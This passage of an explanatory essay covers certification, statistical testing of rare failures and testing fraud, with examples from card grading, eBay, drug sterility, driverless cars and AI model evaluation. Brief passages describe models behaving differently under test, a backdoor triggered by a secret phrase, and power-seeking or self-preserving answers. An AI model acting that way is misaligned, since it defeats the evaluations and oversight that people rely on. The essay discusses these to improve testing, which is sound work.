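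Competition can push certifiers to reveal everything, according to Lizzeri. In the simplified case, a rival could offer exact grades for $10. The owner of a $90 product would switch, keeping $80 instead of $1. Each such owner who left would lower the average value of the products that still had the empty certificate.

Card grading went through this change in 1999, when two firms, SGC and BGS, entered PSA's market. Three years later, Jin and colleagues had the three firms and three dealers each grade the same 212 cards. They rotated the order so that no grader systematically got cards that were more worn. PSA was about as imprecise as the two most experienced dealers. BGS, the last entrant, was the most precise, with an estimated error about 40 percent smaller than PSA's. Both entrants also used half grades, while PSA gave 200 of the 212 cards either an 8 or a 9.

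Buyers seem to have understood that BGS set a higher standard for a 9 than PSA did. A BGS 9 sold for about 2.8 times the price of a PSA 8, compared with 2.1 times for a PSA 9.

The history supports Lizzeri's account of competition better than his account of monopoly, because PSA published ten grades, rather than only a pass, when it had no competitors. The researchers are also cautious about generalizing from this case, because demand for grading jumped when eBay took off and PSA could not easily change its scale without upsetting owners of cards it had already graded.

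More certifiers also means more chances to pass. Owners of cards commonly break them out of the case and try for a better grade elsewhere. In the earlier example, if a defective product can take the strong test three times and its failures stay secret, its chance of passing rises from 10 percent to 27 percent, and the share of defective products among those certified rises from 2.6 percent to 6.3 percent. (This assumes that the test misses defects at random. If it always misses the same ones, trying again makes no difference.)

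### Who should order the test

A seller may want a certificate to get a good price, and a buyer may want one to avoid a bad product. Stahl and Strausz (2017) conclude in *Certification and Market Transparency* that the seller should usually be the one to order it, because a buyer can then learn something even when there is no certificate.

Suppose that in their model one product in five is good, worth $100 to the buyer and costing $50 to make. The others are worth $20 and cost nothing to make. The average product is then worth only $36, so without a test no seller can recover the cost of making a good one. Suppose also that the certifier is always right and that testing costs it nothing.

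If sellers order the test, the certifier can charge them $50. All sellers of good products pay, and only they do, so buyers know that a product without a certificate is bad. Every product then sells at a price that matches its quality.

If buyers order the test, the seller names a price first and the buyer then decides whether to check. Sellers of good products ask $60. Sellers of bad ones ask an honest $20 three times out of four and otherwise bluff by asking $60, so half of the products at that price are bad. Buyers test two thirds of the products priced at $60. Both sides have to be unpredictable, because nobody would bluff if buyers always tested, which would make the tests a waste of money, and every seller of a bad product would bluff if buyers never tested. Some sales of bad products fall through when a test exposes the bluff, and the $20 of value in each is lost.

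The certifier's incentives make this worse. In the example, it earns the most by charging $20, the fee that leaves buyers most uncertain about a product priced at $60. At a fee of $10, only about 15 percent of the products at the higher asking price would be bad, but buyers would need a test less and the certifier would earn less. Selling certificates to sellers avoids this conflict and earns the certifier nearly twice as much.

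This is consistent with practice in the car industry, where the supplier of a part, rather than the carmaker, requests the test in about 80 percent of cases. Consumer magazines are an exception that the theory can explain. If a subsidy or donations keep the price to readers below the cost of testing, it can be better to let buyers order the test, because occasional checks keep sellers honest with fewer tests. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, for example, received €3.5 million from the government in 2012, alongside sales of €39.5 million.

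The case for letting sellers order the test has two weak points. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out the danger that a certifier will favor whoever pays it, and they assume that the seller knows the quality. If an AI developer doesn't know the quality of its own product, buyers can infer little from its decision to order a test, and seller-ordered testing loses its main advantage.

Sometimes the buyer has information that the seller cannot check. In Vietnam, small dairy farmers who supplied a large company under contract could not tell whether it reported the results of its milk tests honestly. In a field experiment described in *Impact of third-party contract enforcement in agricultural markets*, Saenger, Torero and Qaim (2014) gave randomly selected farmers the right to have those results independently verified. These farmers used 12 percent more inputs than the others, and Saenger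 and colleagues report that the farmers' output also rose significantly.

A farmer who suspects that the company will understate the milk's quality has less reason to spend money improving it. The experiment measured how farmers responded to the right to check, and that response does not depend on whether the company had ever cheated. An honest company could gain just as much from giving farmers this right, because they would then have reason to believe it.

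### Pass marks and graded scores

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) show in *Coarse Grades* that when certification is voluntary, a certifier that only wants to inform the public can do better by reporting "pass" than by publishing an exact score, such as 73 out of 100. The exact score tells buyers more about each certified seller, but sellers with middling scores may stay away if their scores will be published.

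Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, sellers know their own quality, and applying costs a seller the value of 40 points of quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply, just as only sellers with fuller boxes labeled their apples when labels were costly. If the certifier publishes only whether quality is above 50, every seller above 50 applies, since a pass is worth 75 and no certificate is worth 25. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives middling sellers a plain pass and the best ones exact scores. Their formulas give the following typical errors (root mean square) in buyers' estimates of quality.

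| What the certifier publishes | Typical error if applying costs 40 | Typical error if applying costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 21 points | 3 points |
| Pass or fail | 14 points | 14 points |
| Pass, with exact scores for the best | 10 points | 1 point |

Without certificates, the error would be 29 points. Pass marks work better than exact scores when applying is expensive, but much worse when it is cheap. The mixed scheme is best in both columns.

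If the law requires sellers to take part, the certifier has no reason to hide the scores. Among environmental labels in developed countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact or finely graded results, while all 5 mandatory ones did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. But five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may prefer to require labels where quality is easy to measure.

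The argument also treats quality as a single number. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that their model does not fit cases such as hazardous chemicals, where a product that fails on one point fails overall. Many AI safety tests are like this, because an AI model that fulfills one type of dangerous request should fail even if it refuses 99 others.

Finer scores are also only as reliable as the measurement behind them, and sellers may not want that measurement to improve. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) studies two competing sellers and a certifier that reports the true quality with some probability and otherwise reports a number drawn at random from the whole market. If the report is right 80 percent of the time and the average quality is 90, a buyer should expect a quality of 96.4 when the score is 98 and 85.2 when it is 84, assuming that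 every seller is certified and shows the result.

Suppose both products have a true quality of 90. An accurate certifier would show them to be identical, and the sellers would undercut each other until neither made a profit. A noisy certifier might report 98 for one and 84 for the other, and the lucky seller could then charge 11.2 more than its rival. But noise also blurs real differences that the seller of a better product could have profited from. In the model, noise lowers sellers' profits overall if buyers care only about expected quality. It can raise profits if buyers are loss-averse, meaning that a product that falls short of expectations bothers them more than the shortfall alone would justify.

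In laboratory markets, sellers earned more with noisy certificates than with accurate ones. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and considerable when products were more alike, with quality ranging from 80 to 100. These laboratory profits don't show that any real industry has lobbied for a less accurate test, but they mean that an industry's support for a certification scheme is poor evidence that the scheme is accurate.

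### Raising the bar on eBay

Raising a certificate's pass mark raises the average quality of both certified and uncertified sellers, even if no seller changes. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 50, certified sellers average 75 and the rest average 25. If the pass mark rises to 80, the averages become 90 and 40. Sellers between 50 and 80 lose out, because buyers who used to assume their quality was 75 now assume it is 40.

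eBay ran something close to this experiment in September 2009, when it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter "Top Rated Seller" badge that took account of low ratings and buyers' complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to about 4 percent. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, used eBay's internal data to compare about 400 product categories, some of which lost far more of their badges than others.

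Prices moved roughly in line with the arithmetic. Over the three months after the change, prices relative to the average for the same product rose 2.7 percent for sellers who had no badge before or after the change, rose 5.4 percent for those who kept one, and fell 0.6 percent for those who lost theirs. The badge also affected behavior, because sellers who lost it and won it back within three months had improved their service. In categories that lost more badges, more new sellers entered at first, but this effect faded after six months. The average quality of new sellers in those categories rose and stayed higher. Hui and colleagues estimate that consumers gained about 2 percent, based on the gap between what auction winners were willing to pay and what they paid.

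Their theory also predicts more entry at both extremes of quality, with the worst sellers drawn in because they now share the unbadged group with some decent ones. The best fifth of new sellers did get significantly better, but the changes at the bottom were not statistically significant. The price effects reflect more than information, since eBay also gave holders of the new badge lower fees and better search positions.

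A badge helps sellers most when buyers have no other way to judge them. Elfenbein and colleagues (2015) found that top-rated status on eBay's UK site helped sellers more when few others had it, when competition was stronger, and when the seller had a short track record.

A stricter standard is not always better. In *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the eBay study, Hui points out that people who order a ride don't need a superstar driver. A ride-sharing company mainly wants to keep out very bad drivers, so it may do better with a lower standard.

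## What a sample of tests can and cannot rule out

How strongly a pass indicates quality depends on the probability that the test detects a defect. The examples so far have assumed this probability, but when a test consists of trying a product many times, a short calculation gives it. It is often lower than a long clean record suggests, and some failure rates are too low to confirm with any affordable number of tests.

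### Detection probability and the rule of three

Suppose a product fails on a fraction p of the occasions when someone uses it. One test then has a 1 − p chance of missing the failure. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, n tests have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all missing it. The chance that at least one test reveals it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A product that fails on average once in 100 uses has only a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 tests. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300 tests.

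More often, testers have already run n tests without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the 95 percent upper bound, which is the failure rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular complication. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out death rates above 3 percent, but not a rate of 2 percent.

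The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects discovered only after a drug's release, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can be higher than the true frequency. If the trials enrolled 300 patients, the rule gives a frequency of up to 1 in 100, even if the real one is 1 in 100,000.

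*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly objects that a cautious bound may lead to bad decisions later. A hospital might have an old drug that causes a complication in 1 percent of patients and a new one that has caused none in 100. If it compares the old drug's 1 percent with the new drug's upper bound of 3 percent, it will keep the old drug, although the new one may well be safer. The paper recommends using everything already known about the product and reporting the full range of uncertainty. For a new kind of product, however, people may disagree about what is already known, and the bound at least does not depend on their opinions.

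### Twenty units from a batch

Makers of injectable drugs check a batch for microbes by taking a sample, often 20 units, and trying to grow microbes from the contents. If 1 percent of a large batch is contaminated, there is about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) that all 20 units will be clean and the test will miss the contamination.

| Share of batch contaminated | Chance that 20 units reveal it | Units needed for a 95% chance |
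|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the example in the last row as a warning in its 2004 guidance on sterile drugs. A batch of 10,000 units with ten contaminated units (0.1 percent) would pass 98 percent of the time. Doubling the sample to 40 units would raise the chance of detection to only 3.9 percent, according to Prince's *USP Sterility Test*, an article from a testing laboratory.

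Under the earlier formula, if sterile batches always pass, a pass reduces the odds that a batch is 1 percent contaminated to 0.82 times their previous value. This test is weaker than the "weak" one in the last section, which had a multiplier of 0.74. The test also destroys each unit it examines. As the FDA acknowledges, nobody can show that a whole batch is sterile without destroying all of it, so assurance comes mainly from checks on the production process.

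Because the test misses so much, the FDA's guidance treats any positive result as serious. Repeat tests would help bad batches pass, as they do with resubmitted trading cards. A second try after a failure would raise the chance of passing from 12 percent to 23 percent for a batch with 10 percent contamination. The FDA therefore allows a new test only if there is conclusive evidence that the contamination happened in the laboratory. If the evidence is unclear, the maker should reject the batch.

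### How many failures to allow

The sterility test tolerates no failures, but a buyer of bolts may be content with a batch in which 1 percent are faulty. Acceptance sampling is the standard way to handle such cases. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan with two numbers, the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defective items that the buyer will tolerate among them, c. The chance of accepting a large batch is the chance of finding c or fewer:

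P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With c = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A graph of the chance of acceptance against the share of defective items is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on three such curves.

| Share defective | 50 inspected, none may fail | 50 inspected, 1 may fail | 200 inspected, 4 may fail |
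|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% accepted | 91% | 95% |
| 2% | 36% | 74% | 63% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% | below 0.01% |

Suppose the buyer and supplier agree that a defect rate of 1 percent is acceptable and 5 percent is not. Allowing no failures in a sample of 50 keeps out most of the bad batches but also rejects 39 percent of the acceptable ones. Allowing one failure rejects fewer acceptable batches but lets through 28 percent of the bad ones. Only the larger sample keeps both errors low. An ideal curve would drop straight from certain acceptance to certain rejection at the agreed limit. *Guidance on the requirements for the development of microbiological criteria*, which concerns food safety, explains that no plan achieves this, but that a larger sample makes the curve steeper, while allowing fewer failures only moves it.

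Any report of a clean test can be read as a sampling plan. If a developer announces that its AI model gave no dangerous answers in 200 tests, the plan is n = 200 and c = 0. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests would pass it 82 percent of the time. Developers could easily publish the curve of pass probability against failure rate with the result, so readers would know which failure rates the test could catch.

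### Failure rates too low to test

Requirements for life-critical software, such as flight controls, have traditionally set the acceptable chance of failure between 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to run the software and watch for failures to confirm that it meets such a requirement.

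A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is this low would take three times as long, with no failures.

Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward does not make the testing time practical. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as testers removed the first few bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

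The one exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. If it receives one input a day in real use but a tester can run ten a second, the test takes 1.3 years. Flight controls don't qualify because they handle ten or more inputs a second in normal operation.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by calculating what a failure-free record predicts. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + T) chance of surviving the next T hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. A 99 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours requires 99,000 hours without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

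Modest levels of reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the UK's defense research laboratory, argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For example, if a safety system has to work only when called upon, and one failure in 10,000 calls is acceptable, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would be enough. Ashmore worries that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

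### Driverless cars

In 2013, human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
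|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower* | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

*With an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The first row applies the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's driverless cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

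The mileage has since grown about two-hundredfold. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is slightly less than the distance in the first row for deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95 percent standard. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

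The evidence is much stronger for less rare outcomes. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. Differences this large can be detected in far fewer miles than the 20 percent improvement in the RAND table. The figures come from Waymo, but it bases its own cars' crash counts on reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check.

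This does not refute the RAND argument, which was about proof before release, because Waymo gathered its miles largely by carrying passengers. The record also combines many versions of the software and hardware, because splitting it up would leave too few miles for each. A passenger in the latest version therefore relies partly on the assumption that it is at least as good as the earlier ones. The cities in the data get little or no snow, so the record is weak evidence about driving on icy roads.

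The RAND calculation also assumes no prior knowledge about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. The writer, who had worked on a later analysis of the problem, still thinks strong claims are hard to prove. People who start with good reasons to trust the design need less driving to convince them, but they have to defend those reasons with something other than the driving.

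### One failure in 10,000 requests

The same arithmetic applies to AI testing. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A run of 1,000 tests has a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one such answer, while 100 million uses will produce about 10,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed AI models process billions a day. If a thousand tests produce no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of such answers is still 0.3 percent, which would allow up to 300,000 of them in 100 million uses.

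By the rule of three, a tester needs 3N tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the average number of failures in N uses is below one. Clearing a model for 100 million uses would take 300 million such tests. If 1,000 failures in those 100 million uses were tolerable, 300,000 would be enough. So testing can support claims about an AI model's tendency to give mildly bad advice, where a thousand lapses may be acceptable, much more easily than claims about a failure that must never happen.

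A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, while the engineers Butler and Finelli wrote about could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. But a person or program has to decide whether each answer is dangerous. If the grader recognizes only one dangerous answer in five, the chance of detection in 1,000 tests drops from 9.5 percent to 2 percent. The grader may do even worse with the failures that matter most, such as a subtle security flaw in a long program.

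### Tests that repeat one another

All these figures assume independent tests. A thousand test prompts may come from only 50 basic ideas, each reworded 20 times. If the model always handles all 20 versions of an idea in the same way, the tester has in effect run 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The bound for real prompts will fall somewhere in between, and readers can't work out where if a report gives only the number of prompts.

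Food inspectors have the same difficulty when contamination is confined to one part of a field. In the simulations in *A Validated Preharvest Sampling Simulation*, a typical sample of 60 handfuls of produce missed the contamination in a one-acre field with a single source about 85 percent of the time. A sample of 1,200 handfuls missed it about 5 percent of the time. When contamination was widespread, the result depended on the total amount sampled, and the sampling pattern made little difference.

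An AI model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. If a benchmark uses each question only once, its results cannot show how often this happens.

Suppose two models each score 97 percent on such a benchmark. The first always gets the same 3 percent of questions wrong, so it would still score 97 percent if it had to answer each question correctly ten times. The second has a 3 percent chance of error on every attempt, so it would answer only 74 percent of the questions correctly all ten times. A user who relies on a model for the same task every day would much prefer the first, unless it always gets that task wrong.

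However, a tester who only wants to catch at least one failure does best to use a new prompt each time, since repeating a prompt that the model always handles well won't reveal a failure. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a success was reliable or lucky.

### Inputs that differ from real use

The detection formula also assumes that the tester draws inputs from the same mix that users will send. Suppose 1 percent of requests to a model are in a language the tester never tried, and the model gives dangerous answers to 1 percent of those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the tester has no chance of detecting these failures, however many tests are run in other languages.

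The mix of requests also changes over time. People find new uses for a model after its release, and attackers look for prompts that work and share them. An attack that was one in a billion before release could become common within a week. For this kind of failure, the tester has no fixed failure rate p to estimate. Some products also behave differently under test, so even testing with a perfect copy of users' requests could give misleading results.

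A test set made up of questions that earlier models got wrong tends to be harder than real use. So its scores can show where a model is weak, but not how often it will make mistakes in a user's own work.

### Looking where failures are likely

In red-teaming, testers look for rare failures by deliberately trying to cause them instead of sampling at random. If a skilled attacker can raise the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 per ordinary request to 1 in 50 per attempt, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one failure.

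A successful search proves that the defect exists, which random testing may never do, but it does not show how often the defect will matter. As Jones and colleagues point out, optimizing for a failure can turn up cases too rare to arise in practice. A search can also miss failures because the searchers look in the wrong place or stop too soon, so a failed search is hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply to it, since the attempts were neither independent nor drawn from normal use, and its value depends on the searchers' skill. One way to test that skill is to give them a product with a known defect and see whether they find it.

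Stratified sampling is a compromise between searching and random testing. The tester divides the product's uses into classes and tests each class separately, with extra tests for small or risky ones. If 1 percent of requests are in a neglected language, 10,000 random tests will include about 100 in that language. Those 100 tests have a 63 percent chance of catching a failure that affects 1 percent of requests in the language, while 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch it. Because the tester knows how common each class is in real use, it can still estimate the overall failure rate.

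The FDA likewise advises makers to take sterility samples from the beginning, middle and end of a production run, and around interruptions, because investigators have often traced sterility failures to unusual interventions on the production line.

Stratification helps only if the classes are related to the defect. In the study of contaminated fields, stratified sampling performed about as well as simple random sampling, presumably because the way the field was divided gave no clue to where the contamination was. Testers of a new AI model will often have the same problem. They can stratify by language, subject and length of conversation, but the failure may depend on something nobody has thought to list. Stratifying also leaves fewer tests for each class, which makes it harder to rule out failures there. If 1,000 tests spread evenly over ten classes find no failures, the upper bound on the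 failure rate in each class is 3 percent.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still include near misses, which Jones and colleagues use to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer from the model will show the unwanted behavior. A request may never produce the behavior in ordinary testing and still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can measure this probability by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence.

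The researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of requests should shrink −ln p for the highest probability by the same factor.

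Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, the chance has gone from 1 in 10^6 to 1 in 10^4, so the exponent has fallen by a third. If the exponent falls by another third, to 2.67, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a chance of about 1 in 460. If it does so again, the worst of 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 60. The tester has seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000, but can already expect some user to send a request that produces a dangerous answer fairly often.

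Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72 percent across all the settings they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72 percent of the time. It also did well at forecasting how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, though such answers may not reflect what a model would do in a real task.

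A factor of ten is a large error for some purposes, but it is much better than the result of a clean pass-or-fail test, which gives only an upper bound. The method has two main limits. The researchers forecast at most 1,000 times beyond their test sets, while real use may be millions of times larger. They also drew the test and later requests from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users or attackers change their behavior.

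Extrapolation can also miss defects that give no warning. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase, requests without the phrase may show no raised probability of misbehavior, and a line fitted to them would then fail to predict the defect. Extrapolation is most believable for failures that come in degrees, such as a refusal that weakens as the wording gets more persuasive.

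### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs because it uses real ones. It also covers more uses than any test can. If an AI model fails once in 10,000 uses, the first failure will come after about 10,000 uses, which a popular service may reach within minutes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given request produces the failure) among users' requests, so that a developer could act before the first failure.

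Drug regulators already require studies of this sort. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed an inhaled painkiller after its approval. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, the number they considered feasible within two years. If none of them had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, since some emergency patients have liver trouble whatever painkiller they receive, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug. Monitors of AI models will need comparisons too, for example to tell whether software written with AI has more security flaws than software written without it.

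Monitoring works only if somebody notices the failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a monitor recognizes one failure in 100, the model will have failed about 100 times in a million uses before the first alarm. For credence goods, the share of failures that anyone notices may be even smaller. Even with a perfect monitor, some harm occurs before the alarm. That may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is working instructions for a biological weapon.

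A developer can limit the early harm by releasing a model to a few users first, much as Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars. Releasing it to 1 percent of users would reveal the common failures with 1 percent of the harm. The rarest failures would still appear only at full scale. Evidence from one version also applies less well to the next, and if a developer replaces its model every few months, users may be relying on a version that has been in service for only a few weeks.

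## Whether the product tested is the product sold

Sampling calculations apply only if the tester examined the same product that buyers use, and if it behaved during the test as it does in use. These conditions can fail in four ways.

| | What happens | Case | Would the same test on a unit bought in a shop reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The seller shows the tester one product and sells another | PIP breast implants | Yes |
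| Exploiting a proxy | The product does well on the measurement but not on the quality that the measurement stands for | Melamine in milk | No |
| Recognizing the test | The product behaves differently during a test | Volkswagen diesel cars | No |
| Change after the test | The seller alters the product once it has passed | Implants with unreported changes, updated AI models | Yes, until the next change |

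### Implants filled with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began selling silicone breast implants in France in April 2001. European law required a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier that the maker picks from an official list, and PIP picked TÜV Rheinland. The certified design used a gel from the supplier NuSil, but PIP filled most of its implants with a different gel. According to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), a report by the French health products agency Afssaps, TÜV audited PIP eight times between December 2001 and January 2010, and every audit ended in PIP's favor. French inspectors discovered the fraud seven weeks after the last audit.

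The audits covered PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures and records, and PIP knew when the auditors were coming. Mercer's written evidence to the UK Parliament, *The History of PIP implants and their regulation by TUV Rhineland*, reports that PIP's owner had the wrong materials removed from the site before each inspection and replaced with the certified ones.

The warnings came from health professionals, who reported 5 ruptured PIP implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009, and from an informant, who in November 2009 sent the agency photographs of containers of an undeclared raw material. The rupture reports alone would not have singled PIP out, because by the end of 2009 they covered 0.11 percent of its implants, compared with 0.12 percent of another maker's. After the scandal broke, professionals reported 85 more PIP ruptures from before that date, which would have roughly doubled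 PIP's rate.

Afssaps was not sure that an unannounced visit would have caught PIP years earlier, because the fraud was so well organized. Before it suspected fraud, it had given PIP five days' notice of the inspection that succeeded. But its inspectors arrived knowing that the implants were rupturing, and one had seen a photograph of the containers the day before.

Some checks depend less on surprise. Inspectors can choose the samples themselves, as the French agency Afssaps did, or buy finished implants from distributors. They can also compare a factory's purchases with its output, as Afssaps later recommended. A company that sells 10,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs three tonnes of certified gel. If its supplier delivered only one tonne, most of the implants must contain something else.

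A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV on similar grounds, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that the law at the time gave certifiers no general duty to visit unannounced, examine the devices or look at business records. They had to investigate only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. Patients therefore could not infer from the certificate that anyone had checked the gel.

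### A protein test that measured nitrogen

Laboratories usually estimate the protein in food with the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen. Nitrogen serves as a proxy because it is easier to measure than protein and normally rises and falls with it. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so with the standard conversion for milk, one gram of melamine counts as about four grams of protein.

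In China, people at milk collection stations added melamine to watered-down milk to make it seem to contain enough protein. Some of the milk went into infant formula, and the chemical caused kidney stones. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) counts about 294,000 cases and six deaths by December 1, 2008. Investigators found contaminated formula from 22 manufacturers.

Unlike PIP's auditors, the laboratories could test the milk that customers would drink. Random samples and surprise visits would have made no difference, because the milk did contain the nitrogen that the tests measured. Nitrogen is a good guide to protein in unadulterated milk, but once buyers reject milk with too little nitrogen, anyone who waters down milk has a reason to add nitrogen from a cheaper source.

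Testing for melamine detects only one way of faking protein content. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* notes that adulterators also use urea, which the Kjeldahl method also counts as protein. A test that measures protein itself would be harder to cheat.

The weakness had already appeared before 2008. Melamine poisoned pets in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, where someone had added it to a pet food ingredient. Once children fell ill, the evidence took months to reach the provincial government. Parents complained to Sanlu, the manufacturer at the center of the scandal, as early as December 2007. Sanlu detected melamine in June 2008 and told the local government in August, and the provincial government learned of it only on September 9.

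### Cars that detected the test

Volkswagen sold the same diesel cars that had passed a test accurately measuring the relevant emissions, but the cars ran differently on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

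Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The same two cars emitted about half the limit or less on the official test cycle in a California state laboratory.

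The comparison worked because the researchers tested the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. They did not need to know anything about the software, but they did have to rule out innocent explanations. They checked the cars for fault codes and measured with the engines already warm, when emissions should be lower than after a cold start. Difficult driving can also raise emissions, so a gap between laboratory and road does not prove cheating. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, which they identified only by letter. The university's news site later named the maker in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

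The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, sixteen months after the researchers' report, and announced a week later that it would begin screening for such software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

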